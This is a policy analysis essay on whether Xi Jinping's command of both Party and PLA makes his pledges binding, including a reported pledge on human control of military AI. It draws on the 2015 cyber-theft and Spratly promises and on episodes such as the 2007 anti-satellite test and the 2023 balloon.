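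Dong, the defence minister and China's chief military diplomat, was not in Shenzhen. According to Chen, he was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November. If the presidents reached an agreement on military operations, they did so without him present. Xi can make a promise about the military without his defence minister there, and Xinhua named no other Chinese participant, so another officer may have attended.

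A week after Shenzhen, Chen answered two journalists' questions about matters raised by the presidents' meeting and did not mention AI in either answer. The first journalist asked whether, in light of the meeting, China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. Chen did not answer directly, but said that China was willing to work with the United States to implement the two presidents' important consensus. The other raised Trump's remark in Shenzhen that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, and Chen gave China's standard position on Taiwan.

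The phrase about implementing the consensus is the ministry's usual way of saying that military contacts follow the political leadership, so it is not good evidence that the pledge had reached the military. Chen had used almost the same words on 13 November about the working group in Washington, six days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. In the press conference after Shenzhen, Chen also described Dong's trip to Europe as putting into practice the consensus between Chinese leaders and those of Italy and Britain, and spoke of implementing a consensus with India on the border. The phrase confirms that the PLA accepts Xi's lead in foreign relations, but it doesn't show whether anyone has told the PLA what he agreed about AI.

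At the same press conference, Chen called studying a new decision on Party discipline a major political task for the whole military. The Party's Central Committee, its body of senior officials, had adopted the decision in late October. Within a month, teams of lecturers were touring the armed forces to explain it, answer questions and hold discussions with officers and soldiers. A promise to a foreign president would never get a lecture tour, and a rule about weapons might be issued in secret. But the Party uses campaigns like this to make sure soldiers know what it wants from them, and there is no public sign of even a modest one on human control of AI.

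### What Xi told the PLA about AI

Xi has given the armed forces a much clearer message about using AI. On 30 July, two days before the PLA's anniversary, he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, that the PLA should "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies", develop its network information systems and gradually build "an intelligent military system". The Indian news agency PTI reported the speech in ThePrint's *Enhance use of AI to develop ‘intelligent military’* (2026).

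The headline slightly overstates the speech. PTI explained that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools", which isn't quite right, because a drone flown by a pilot on the ground is unmanned but may use no AI. Still, the word "intelligent" echoes the PLA's "intelligentization" programme, so PTI got the main point right. The speech also wasn't strictly an order, and someone would have to turn it into plans, budgets and weapons programmes.

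The speech did give the people doing that work a goal. Xi said combat capability was the ultimate objective and the criterion for judging military modernisation. He called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions and better supervision of major projects, and he reminded the PLA of its goals for its 2027 centenary. He also insisted on the Party's absolute leadership of the armed forces, the closest the reported speech came to a limit on machines. PTI's report does not mention a person approving what an intelligent weapon does.

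Work on unmanned weapons was moving quickly by the autumn. In CNR's *2026年11月上旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), a defence ministry briefing from 6 November, Chen described the first take-off and landing of the Attack-21 stealth drone on the warship *Sichuan* as an important achievement in building new types of combat forces. The drone can find and strike targets. The air force plans a section on unmanned combat at the Zhuhai air show, which opens on 7 December.

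None of this breaks the reported pledge. An aircraft that lands on a ship without a pilot doesn't necessarily choose its own targets, and the flight came before Shenzhen. Weapons take years to design and buy, so it is too soon, a few weeks after Shenzhen, to tell whether the PLA has changed course. Better evidence would be a new rule on who must approve an attack, or a decision to give up some autonomy that the PLA had planned to use, but no such rule or decision is publicly known.

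### Two messages from one commander

Xi probably sees no conflict between calling for human control and calling for more intelligent weapons, since an army can build more capable drones and still keep people in charge of them.

The conflict appears in the design of particular weapons. For example, designers have to decide what an attack drone does when an enemy jams the radio link to its operator. They can program it to return, which keeps a human in charge but makes the drone useless whenever the jamming works. Or they can program it to carry on and choose a target by itself, which will do better in a test of combat capability. Xi will not make that choice himself. Engineers and officers will make it according to what they think he wants most.

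Xi's command of both the Party and the military ought to help him enforce a promise on military AI. He could rule that no intelligent weapon passes its combat tests unless a person can approve or stop an attack, even under jamming, and no other commander could overrule him. Because the tests that measure performance would also check for human control, officers who ignored the rule would fail tests that matter to their careers. Such a rule would be a strong reason to expect his promise to bind the PLA.

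According to the public record, Xi has done it only for performance. An officer who delivers a working drone by 2027 can show that he has carried out Xi's wishes. An officer who delivers a slower one, to give the operator time to think, has to justify the delay by citing a television interview with an American minister. Most officers, including loyal ones, will readily choose the first option.

Because Xi both made the promise to Trump and commands the PLA, he can also withdraw it easily. He could decide in a crisis that drones should carry on without their operators. No officer could hold him to the promise, and nobody outside a small circle would have to know he had broken it. His dual role therefore makes it easier for him either to impose restraint or to drop it. The ease of dropping it matters more at present, because he has given the PLA a public reason to expand its use of AI but no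 known instruction on where to stop.

Nobody has reported a breach, so it is too early to ask whether Xi knows of one. Because "major" and "involved" are undefined, two honest observers could disagree about whether a particular strike was a breach. Xi should learn from the tests he called for whether a weapon works, but unless he asks for more, he won't learn whether the person approving its attacks had two minutes or two seconds to decide. Washington might notice a problem first and raise it through the new incident channel, but Xi would then have to rely on the PLA to explain what its own weapon had done.

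## September 2015: Xi's promises on cyber theft and the Spratly Islands

The AI pledges are too recent or too undemanding to reveal much about Xi's hold over the PLA, but two promises he made in 2015 can be judged over a longer period. At a White House news conference with President Barack Obama on 25 September, Xi said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. In the same statement, he said that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which China calls the Nansha Islands. Both remarks appear in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

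Xi had led both the Party and the military for almost three years by then, so he had the same authority over the military when he made each promise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the countries issued no joint statement and conveyed the results partly through the press conference. Obama presented the promise on hacking as an agreement between the two governments, while Xi alone made the statement on the islands.

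### What Xi promised on hacking

Unlike the Lima pledge, the promise on hacking required the PLA to stop something it was already doing. According to an analysis in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, the PLA's signals intelligence department (3PLA) regularly served Chinese state-owned companies. In 2012 the oil company CNOOC asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas firms to help it in negotiations. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and others.

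Mattis (2015), in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace*, quotes the full commitment, under which neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Because of the last clause, the commitment did not cover ordinary spying. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, point out that an attack on a defence contractor, or on a company whose products have both civilian and military uses, might fall outside the agreement because the motive could be national security. Stolen navigation software, for example, could help a navy or an electronics company, and an outsider can rarely tell which will receive it.

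The word "knowingly" left another gap. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people on Chinese soil, and Obama said he completely understood. They were talking about private hackers, but the same reasoning could excuse a soldier who sold his skills after hours, because a government that never asks what its soldiers do off duty is not knowingly supporting their hacking. The wording therefore made ignorance a defence, which is a problem because the army controls what its leaders hear.

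Under the agreement, a high-level dialogue would meet twice a year and, according to the Congressional Research Service, review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. On 30 November, two months after the visit, the White House (2015) reported that Obama had pressed Xi in person for "full adherence" to the cyber commitments.

No order telling the PLA to stop economic espionage is publicly known. Mattis found that Chinese official sources mentioned such espionage only to deny it, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman was still rejecting "unfounded accusations" in December 2015. Beijing could hardly have published an order to stop without contradicting these denials. An order to keep humans in control of AI would not require a similar admission, so the lack of a public order after Shenzhen needs a different explanation.

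### The count of intrusions

The best-known measurement is *Redline Drawn*, which the American cybersecurity company FireEye published in 2016, nine months after the pledge. FireEye examined activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations and the rest in 25 other countries. The number of break-ins active each month began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama made their agreement.

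FireEye published the monthly numbers only as a graph. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) give figures for specific months, as do Segal and Laskai.

| Month | Intrusions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal and Laskai |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
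| April 2014 | more than 70 | FCW |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | FCW |

On these figures, about nine-tenths of the fall had already happened when Xi spoke, so it is hard to credit the pledge with most of it. The prospect of the summit may have reduced hacking beforehand, though. FireEye noticed a further drop in the run-up to Xi's visit and thought someone might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. If so, somebody in Beijing could reduce the activity at short notice, which would be evidence of command but not much evidence about the effect of promises.

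The count has weaknesses. FireEye saw mainly what happened on its clients' networks, and hackers who learned to avoid detection would have dropped out of the count even if they kept working. The 72 groups included soldiers, civilian agencies, contractors, patriotic amateurs and perhaps criminals, so the total does not measure the PLA's activity alone. But FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. The directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said that year that Chinese hacking had fallen.

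The hacking continued after Xi's pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group had entered an American high-tech company in August 2015, the month before the pledge, and was still there the following March, collecting data on navigation software. Another installed a back door at an American aerospace company in September or October. FireEye did not see data leave the aerospace company, and in several other cases the hackers also seemed to be preparing for theft rather than carrying it out. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) carried a Reuters report that China appeared to be keeping its word. But a senior Obama administration official quoted by NDTV Gadgets said the government was not ready to declare that China was fully complying.

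### Why the PLA cut back

The evidence about the PLA itself comes mostly from American officials. In November 2015 they told the Washington Post that the army had scaled back its theft of commercial secrets after the May 2014 indictments and had not substantially returned to it, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). The officials worked for the government that had brought the charges, so they had some interest in believing this. But the dates support their account, since the monthly count was still above 70 in April 2014, the month before the indictments, and began to decline in the middle of the year.

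Publicity without charges had had much less effect. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of theft to the PLA's Unit 61398 in Shanghai. The count then rose until at least September. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying that year had made it easier for Beijing to dismiss the accusations. In 2014 Washington went further by charging serving officers and putting their faces on wanted posters. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but Chinese leaders now had to assume that American investigators could trace an operation to an individual officer.

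The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline. Obama signed the order allowing such sanctions in April 2015, and reports that he was preparing to use it appeared that summer. But the threat does explain why Xi made the pledge. Segal and Laskai write that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Party's most senior officials, to negotiate an agreement before sanctions could overshadow Xi's first summit in Washington. The threat probably also contributed to the further drop before the visit.

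Xi's campaign against corruption is a more domestic explanation. The 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned company "hired" Unit 61398 to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. If PLA hackers were earning money on the side, Xi had his own reason to stop them, since he was cracking down on military moonlighting. Mattis compares this possibility with 1998, when Jiang Zemin ordered the PLA to give up much of its business empire. Mattis expected such a crackdown to reduce hacking gradually, with junior officers unsure of the new limits and asking their superiors before acting. The graph shows a gradual fall, but the campaign was under way in January 2013 and hacking kept rising for months afterwards, so the campaign probably wasn't enough by itself.

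James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement "because they're trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". He also thought that ending commercial hacking would be a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units, though no great loss for China. His account is the best evidence in the episode for the dual-role argument, because it suggests that Xi could make units give up an activity they profited from.

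The army's reorganisation fits the timing of the decline worst. Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which took over the PLA's cyber units, on the last day of 2015, when most of the decline was over. Plans for the new force may have disrupted the units earlier, and its creation probably helped to keep them away from commercial work afterwards. Priscilla Moriuchi says in McClatchy's *China ramps up hacking of U.S. high-tech companies* (2018) that the old hacking units "were dissolved and absorbed" into the new force. The article suggests that Chinese hacking may have picked up again because that upheaval had ended, in which case the reorganisation caused part of the lull.

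No one can separate these causes cleanly, and Mattis warned at the time against trying. Most likely, the indictments persuaded Chinese leaders that the army's commercial hacking had become an embarrassment, at a time when Xi already wanted the PLA to stop freelancing and prepare for war. The threat of sanctions then led him to promise Obama a change that was largely under way. Daniel McWhorter, a FireEye vice-president, took this view, saying the agreement was feasible because China had already changed direction.

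On that reading, Xi's authority changed what the PLA did, and the pledge itself added little. The change was also easier to impose than it looks. Commercial theft enriched particular units and their customers but did almost nothing to prepare the army to fight, so an officer who resisted could not claim to be defending China's combat power.

### How the work moved to the Ministry of State Security

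While the PLA was scaling back its hacking, some officials and private analysts saw evidence that China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), was still conducting significant commercial espionage, according to a November 2015 Washington Post report summarised in the Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry*. Infosecurity Magazine's *China's Military Has Reduced Cyber Espionage Attacks* describes the ministry as better than the PLA at hiding its tracks. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by February 2016 the security company CrowdStrike had found more signs of Chinese civilian agencies targeting foreign healthcare and technology firms for economic benefit.

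Theft of intellectual property tapered off for about a year after the agreement and then came back "in full force", according to Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, quoted in CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency*. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite-navigation firm Trimble for commercial advantage. A year later they charged two members of the hacking group APT10. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* (2018) describes the two men as working in association with the Ministry of State Security's Tianjin bureau, in a campaign that had lasted more than a decade and continued into 2018.

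In November 2018 a reporter asked Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, whether China was violating the 2015 agreement. "We think they are," he said, according to the South China Morning Post. He added that attacks had still dropped dramatically since the agreement, and that the matter was "not black and white".

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) found that China had reassigned most global cyberespionage from the PLA to the MSS, which often employs contractors. Adam Kozy, a consultant who testified to the commission, dated the change to around 2015 and gave four reasons: the MSS was technically better, using it would end the embarrassing exposures of PLA hackers, the handover gave the PLA's cyber units time to settle into the Strategic Support Force, and it gave China an "off ramp" in its negotiations with the United States. If Kozy is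 right, Chinese officials were preparing for the MSS to take over the spying while Xi was preparing to promise restraint.

Mattis had described this outcome in December 2015 as his worst case. He noted that the ministry could find contractors whose work it could deny and whom the police could arrest to appease a foreign government. Beijing had just announced arrests over the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

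The promise still covered the theft after the handover, because the ministry is part of the government and the text applied to each "country's government". Segal and Laskai give two explanations for the ministry's behaviour. Beijing may always have meant to go on stealing and only wanted to stop getting caught. Or it may have restrained itself while relations were good and lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investment. The long APT10 campaign supports the first explanation, at least for that part of the ministry. The year-long lull that Alperovitch saw and the lasting drop that Joyce described suggest that some restraint was real.

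China's restraint also varied by country. Segal and Laskai note that in 2015, as China reduced its attacks in the United States, it increased them elsewhere, particularly in South-East Asia. One group tracked by FireEye apparently stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014, but kept using servers in the United States while it attacked targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

Xi may not have known about each contractor, but he probably knew about the ministry's programme and tolerated it. It ran for years, Washington complained about it in public, and it served his industrial goals. He had also led the Party's top body on cyber policy since February 2014. Mattis thought Xi had strong political control of the ministry after the removal of several vice-ministers, and its later head, Chen Wenqing, was a close associate of his.

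It is safer to say that the PLA scaled back its hacking than that it stopped. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute with breaking into the credit agency Equifax, a theft that JURIST's *US indicts four Chinese military members over Equifax hacking* (2020) dates to 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* alleges that they took the personal details of about 145 million Americans, along with Equifax's database designs, which the prosecutors counted as trade secrets. No court has tested these accusations. The case is also not a clear breach of the pledge, because the personal details would be useful for ordinary intelligence work, which the pledge allowed.

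### "China does not intend to pursue militarization"

Xi said in the Rose Garden that China's construction in the Spratlys did "not target or impact any country, and China does not intend to pursue militarization". He began the passage by asserting that islands in the South China Sea had been Chinese territory since ancient times and that China had the right to uphold its sovereignty. He was defending the construction, and he included the remark on militarisation to make it sound harmless.

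The sentence is a much weaker commitment than the one on hacking. "Does not intend" describes only an intention at the time, which could change without anyone breaking a promise. Xi also did not define "militarization". He might have meant sending any troops or weapons to the islands, or only turning them into bases for attack. Under the second meaning, he could call a runway or an air-defence battery protection for Chinese territory. The sentence included no date, no limit and no plan for the two sides to meet and review compliance.

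Obama listed the Spratly Islands under "candid discussions" and did not describe Xi's statement about them as an agreement. He said he had conveyed his concerns about land reclamation, construction and militarisation. The two issues also differ in the White House account of the November meeting, where Obama demanded full adherence on hacking but spoke only of resolving differences at sea peacefully and lawfully.

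In August 2014 China rejected a proposal by the United States and the Philippines to freeze island-building, according to FireEye's survey of regional tensions. Other countries could easily have verified a freeze by counting dredgers. That September a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said the work fell entirely within China's sovereignty and was mainly meant to improve conditions for the people stationed on the islands. Xi's statement a year later let the dredging continue and offered a reassurance about its purpose.

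Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) reported the reassurance the same day, and its headline made Xi's intention sound closer to a decision. An officer who read it would have known what his chairman had told the Americans about the islands. He would have learned less about military AI from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen. But a news report is not an order, and an officer told to build something on the islands could reasonably assume that the instruction came from people who knew what Xi had said.

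Xi could not plausibly have been unaware of the construction, as he might be of a faulty weapon that the PLA had hidden from him. He spoke about it himself, on camera, just after Obama had raised it with him in private, and his foreign ministry had been defending it for at least a year. Turning reefs into islands takes fleets of ships, a great deal of money and the cooperation of many agencies, and satellites can photograph the results. Hangars, radars or missile launchers would be just as visible, and foreign governments would complain about them to Xi directly.

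Weapons on the Spratlys would therefore be poor evidence that officers had evaded Xi. More likely, he had changed his mind, had never meant what his listeners heard, or had chosen words vague enough to allow the weapons. Neither better information nor tighter control of the generals would solve any of those problems.

### How an AI pledge compares

Like the promise on hacking, an AI pledge covers conduct that a leader sees little of unless somebody reports it to him, such as the daily work of many small hacking units or the time an operator takes to approve a target. But data theft leaves traces on the victim's computers, so FireEye and the NSA could watch for breaches without China's permission. A drone that picks its own target can leave the same crater as one that waited for an officer's approval, and the PLA holds the log that would distinguish them.

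An AI commitment would also require the PLA to give up something different. The PLA did not need commercial hacking to win wars, but Xi has told it to build intelligent weapons for that purpose. The decline in PLA hacking is thus evidence that he can stop officers from serving their own interests, but much weaker evidence that he could make them accept a limit on their fighting power, or that he would want to.

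The reported Shenzhen pledge is closer to the Spratly statement in its loose wording, so foreign governments would have to argue about what it meant. Because it concerns AI, they would also be unable to see whether anyone was keeping it, whereas they could look at photographs of the islands while arguing about what Xi had meant by militarisation.

The move to the Ministry of State Security suggests another way for an AI pledge to fail. Kozy speculated to the U.S.-China commission that in a war the ministry could give the PLA its recommended targets and the access to enemy networks that the ministry and its contractors had already gained. If AI at the ministry had chosen those targets and a PLA officer then approved the attack, the PLA could say that a human had made the military decision, even though a civilian agency's AI had largely determined it. The 2015 text at least covered the whole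 of each government, whereas Bessent described a promise about military decisions, which might not cover the ministry.

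## Four military actions the leader may not have known about, 2007 to 2023

Xi probably knew about most of the conduct behind his 2015 promises. Sceptics rely more on occasions when a Chinese leader seems to have learned from foreigners what his own forces had done. This may have happened when the PLA destroyed a satellite in 2007, flew a new stealth fighter during an American defence secretary's visit in 2011, faced off with Indian troops while Xi was in India in 2014, and let a surveillance balloon drift over the United States in 2023. Hu Jintao led both the Party and the military during the first two episodes, and Xi led both during the last two, so if they were unaware, holding both posts had not kept them informed.

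### The anti-satellite test of January 2007

On 11 January 2007 the PLA fired a ballistic missile from a mobile launcher near the Xichang space centre and destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite about 530 miles up. *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test* (Kan, 2007) cites an estimate of 950 pieces of debris at least four inches across. The debris raised the risk of collision for about 700 spacecraft. China gave no warning, although its diplomats had long called for a treaty against weapons in space.

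The White House made the test public on 18 January. Mulvenon, in *Rogue Warriors?*, collected what Chinese officials said next.

| Date | Official | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Foreign ministry spokesman | He had seen only the foreign reports and could not comment on them |
| 19 January | Defence ministry's foreign affairs office | It was "not aware of that test" |
| 20–21 January | Foreign ministry, in private | It confirmed the test to a US assistant secretary of state |
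| 23 January | Foreign ministry spokesman | He confirmed the test in public and said it threatened no country |

The delay led Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, to ask how high in the Chinese government officials had known about and approved the test. Kan reports that Richard Lawless, a senior Pentagon official, called such speculation "farfetched" because Hu chaired the CMC. Lawless assumed that a commander must know what his forces are doing, an assumption that sceptics of Xi's AI pledges doubt.

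Hu almost certainly knew about the programme. The PLA had tested the weapon three times between September 2004 and February 2006. Saunders and Lutes (2007), in *China's ASAT Test*, report that experts at a National Defense University roundtable in Washington agreed that he had almost certainly approved the testing programme, and that some thought he might have approved each test. Several Chinese scholars told American diplomats that Hu must have known in advance but that the foreign ministry probably had not, according to the leaked cable *Chinese Scholars Comment on Anti-Satellite Test* (U.S. Embassy Beijing, 2007). None of the scholars had known about the test, so they were reasoning from how the system usually worked.

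Mulvenon considered three possibilities: Hu knew nothing, he knew about the programme but not the test date, or he knew about the test and misjudged the reaction abroad. He thought it most plausible that Hu had not known the date. He also suggested watching for punishments, and named Chen Bingde, whose department had almost certainly carried out the test. That September Chen became chief of the general staff. Hu is unlikely to have wanted to promote a man who had hidden a space weapon from him, but his vice-chairmen had so much control over appointments that the promotion doesn't prove Chen had kept him informed.

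Hu may also have approved the test without understanding its consequences. Some experts at the Washington roundtable suspected that nobody had told senior leaders about the danger from debris. One of the Chinese scholars thought the PLA might have presented the test in highly technical terms that hid its international implications. Lewis (2007), in *Yes, Virginia, ASATs Are Threatening*, concluded from talks with Chinese technical experts that the strength of the foreign reaction had surprised the leadership. The United States had watched the earlier tests without protesting publicly, which would have encouraged Chinese leaders to expect a weaker reaction.

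The episode is therefore good evidence that the PLA had not told the foreign ministry, but weak evidence that Hu was surprised. It also suggests that a leader's approval can mean little if the briefing leaves out important information.

### How a stovepipe works

Swaine's *China's Assertive Behavior Part Three* gives the fullest explanation of how the military can act without the leader's knowledge even when no one disobeys orders. It draws on conversations with Chinese officers, officials and scholars, and describes the system before Xi's military reforms.

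Senior leaders approve a weapons programme or a type of operation, and the PLA then works out the details, including the dates. CMC meetings reportedly did not cover such "purely military" matters, and Swaine judged that the chairman was "almost certainly not told beforehand" about individual tests, small patrols or the rules for intercepting foreign surveillance ships.

The PLA also often left out officers who could have foreseen diplomatic trouble. A senior PLA officer told Swaine that the departments that ran operations and tests outranked the PLA's own foreign affairs and intelligence offices and routinely did not consult them. The foreign affairs office mainly arranged exchanges with other militaries and was not responsible for judging how a missile test would look abroad. No regulation required anyone to tell the foreign ministry. The navy apparently did not tell it in November 2004,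 when it planned to send a nuclear submarine through Japanese waters, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test*.

Secrecy made the separation worse. A participant in a roundtable described by Saunders and Lutes suggested that two small groups had known about the satellite weapon: the leaders who approved it and the engineers and officers who built and tested it. If the groups barely overlapped, few people would have known both the test date and what the leadership was telling foreign governments.

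Complaints from other governments face the same barriers in the opposite direction. Foreign diplomats ask the foreign ministry, which cannot order the PLA to answer, and even a premier may be unable to. *Civil-Military "Rules of the Game"* (Scobell, 2017) recounts that after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Premier Wen Jiabao tried to put the government's and the PLA's relief headquarters in the same place. CMC vice-chairman Guo Boxiong reportedly resisted because the premier was not in his chain of command. Only the CMC chairman heads both the civilian and the military systems, so a serious enquiry may have to wait for him.

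Swaine found that civilian leaders, not the PLA, made the basic decisions in China's foreign policy, and that the military had freedom in how it carried them out. He also thought the leaders probably seldom asked about particular operations, so they were partly responsible for not knowing about them. A chairman as powerful as Xi could require the military to tell him.

Xi has since abolished the General Staff Department, whose internal ranking explained part of the problem. His national security commission also sends some military reports to senior Party officials. Of the four actions, only the balloon episode can show whether changes like these were enough.

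### The J-20's flight during Robert Gates's visit

On 11 January 2011, China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, made a test flight at Chengdu a few hours before President Hu Jintao met US Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who was in Beijing to improve relations between the two militaries. When Gates raised the flight, neither Hu nor the other civilians in the room seemed to know about it, according to a senior American defense official cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011). Hu then confirmed the flight and told Gates that it was a "preplanned test" unconnected with his visit.

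The next day Xinhua quoted unnamed defence ministry officials as saying the test was not aimed at any country. According to The New York Times' *Test Unrelated to Gates Visit, China Says* (2011), Chinese officials did not respond to the claim that the military had kept Hu uninformed.

Gates expressed stronger doubts about Hu's control of the PLA over time. At first he said that he took Hu at his word, although the civilian leaders had "seemed surprised". In the Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (14 January 2011), he spoke of a "disconnect" between China's civilian and military leaders, and linked the flight to the 2007 satellite test and a 2009 confrontation between Chinese vessels and an American surveillance ship. By 2014, according to the South China Morning Post, he was saying that Hu "did not have strong control" of the PLA and citing the J-20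 as the best example. He had learned nothing more about the flight, as far as is publicly known, and his main evidence was still how Hu and his advisers had looked when he asked about it.

That evidence is better than anything from 2007, because several Americans watched Hu react. But he was probably surprised only by the date. Five days earlier he had signed an order as CMC chairman commending an engineer for work on jet engines. *Hu Knew About The J-20 Test Flight?*, a post on the China blog Sinocism, argued that the award must have been connected with the J-20, so Hu could hardly have been unaware of the aircraft's progress. A head of state was also unlikely to deal with test schedules. Swaine told The New York Times that engineers at local factories had more say over them than political or military leaders.

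Some observers thought China had staged the flight as a warning. Another Sinocism post asked whether Hu was involved. In written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the political scientist Andrew Scobell said a joint plan by civilians and officers was possible but unlikely, because Beijing had a poor record of coordinating them. PLA officers might have chosen the date as a message without consulting Hu. Or nobody might have considered Gates's trip, since it was arranged in haste and the date, 11/1/11, might have seemed lucky. Scobell thought an unintended clash of dates best fitted the PLA's past behaviour, but he could not rule out any of these explanations.

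If Hu was surprised, his staff share the blame. Photographs of the flight had appeared on Chinese military websites a few hours before the meeting, according to NDTV, and nobody seems to have warned him that Gates might bring them up. In that case, the episode was more a failure of coordination than a loss of control, because Hu did not know about one particular event that the public could already see.

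### The standoff at Chumar during Xi's visit to India

India and China have never agreed on their border in the Himalayas, and patrols regularly cross the line that separates their forces. On 10 September 2014, a week before Xi's first visit to India as president, Indian forces detected Chinese intrusions at eight points around Chumar in Ladakh, according to Ranade (2014). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote that Chinese troops had brought in heavy machinery to build a road on land that India claims.

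On 17 September, the day Xi arrived, the PLA began sending about 1,000 more soldiers to a nearby position while local commanders were meeting to settle the dispute. India responded with almost 1,500, Gokhale wrote for the broadcaster NDTV. Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the standoff in his press statement in Delhi, with Xi beside him. China's foreign ministry and leaders made conciliatory statements, but some Chinese media accused India of provoking the incident.

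The case that Xi did not know depends mainly on what he did after returning home. On 21 September he told a meeting of PLA chiefs of staff that their headquarters must have "absolute loyalty" to the Party and "guarantee a smooth chain of command", according to domain-b's *China's Xi talks of war amidst border standoff with India*. India Writes suggested he was showing displeasure with the commanders at Chumar. Gateway House's *Chumar incursion* (2014) speculated that rivals, perhaps including "rogue" officers angry about his corruption investigations, had tried to embarrass him.

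The speech is weak evidence for either claim, because Xi constantly demanded loyalty from the PLA and the military press was about to begin a campaign on the chairman's final say. The theory about angry officers offers a motive but doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

Other Indian writers believed that Beijing had planned the intrusion. Sawhney (2014) argued in *President Xi Jinping Checks Prime Minister Modi* that China had timed it to humble Modi at home. The intrusion had a precedent in 2013, when Chinese troops camped in another disputed area shortly before Premier Li Keqiang visited India. According to Ranade, Chinese embassy officials said privately that the Politburo had approved that operation after judging that India would not cancel Li's visit. The officials may have known this, or they may have preferred looking ruthless to admitting that the army had surprised them.

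The timing may also have been a coincidence. India reported more than 400 Chinese incursions in 2013, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Crossing the Line At Odd Times* (2014), so a patrol was likely to cross the line during any visit. But coincidence is a less convincing explanation for the 1,000 extra soldiers on the day Xi arrived.

Xi knew about the standoff once Modi raised it with him, whatever he had known before. After Xi returned to China, domain-b reported that more than 1,000 Chinese troops were still at Chumar, so ignorance on his part can't explain why they stayed. Either he had not told them to leave or they were slow to obey, and any order he gave is not public. The standoff ended peacefully later that month. Chumar therefore doesn't show that the PLA had kept Xi uninformed. It is just as compatible with Xi being content to let his soldiers apply pressure while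 he talked about friendship.

### The balloon over the United States

In late January 2023, a Chinese balloon carrying surveillance equipment drifted over Alaska and Canada and then across the continental United States. On 3 February, the day after the Pentagon disclosed its presence, China's foreign ministry called it a civilian airship used mainly for weather research and expressed regret that it had gone off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed an imminent trip to Beijing. An American fighter shot the balloon down off the Atlantic coast on 4 February. China continued to say it was a stray weather craft with no military purpose, as Smith (2023) reported for Hong Kong Free Press.

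President Biden first suggested in public on 17 June that China's leaders had not known where the balloon was or what was in it, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Says He Hopes to Meet Xi Again in Next Several Months*. Three days later he told donors in California that Xi was upset because "he didn't know it was there". He added that the balloon had blown off course and that Xi had "denied it was even there" after the Americans shot it down, as quoted in Axios' *Biden refers to China's Xi as a dictator* (2023). That denial is hard to reconcile with the public record, since China's foreign ministry had acknowledged the balloon the day before it was shot down.

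Biden was improvising at a fundraiser when he made the claim about Xi, but a person familiar with the matter said that it accurately reflected American intelligence, according to KTVZ's *Fierce backlash in Beijing to Biden likening Xi to a dictator*. In September, The Japan Times (2023) reported that the PLA had originally aimed the balloon at American bases in Guam and Hawaii, and that American agencies had concluded that the PLA had not informed Xi until the balloon was over the United States. The agencies also learned that he was enraged with senior generals, although he did not oppose risky spying as such.

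The agencies have not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came from an intercepted conversation, a human source or guesswork. Xi might also have been angry about the embarrassment even if he had known about the flight. The story was also convenient because, as The Diplomat (2014) had pointed out in discussing Gates's memoir, blaming a rogue general does less damage to relations than blaming China's leader. Gates thought that Xi's firmer control had made this excuse obsolete, but Biden used a version of it just as his government was trying to repair relations.

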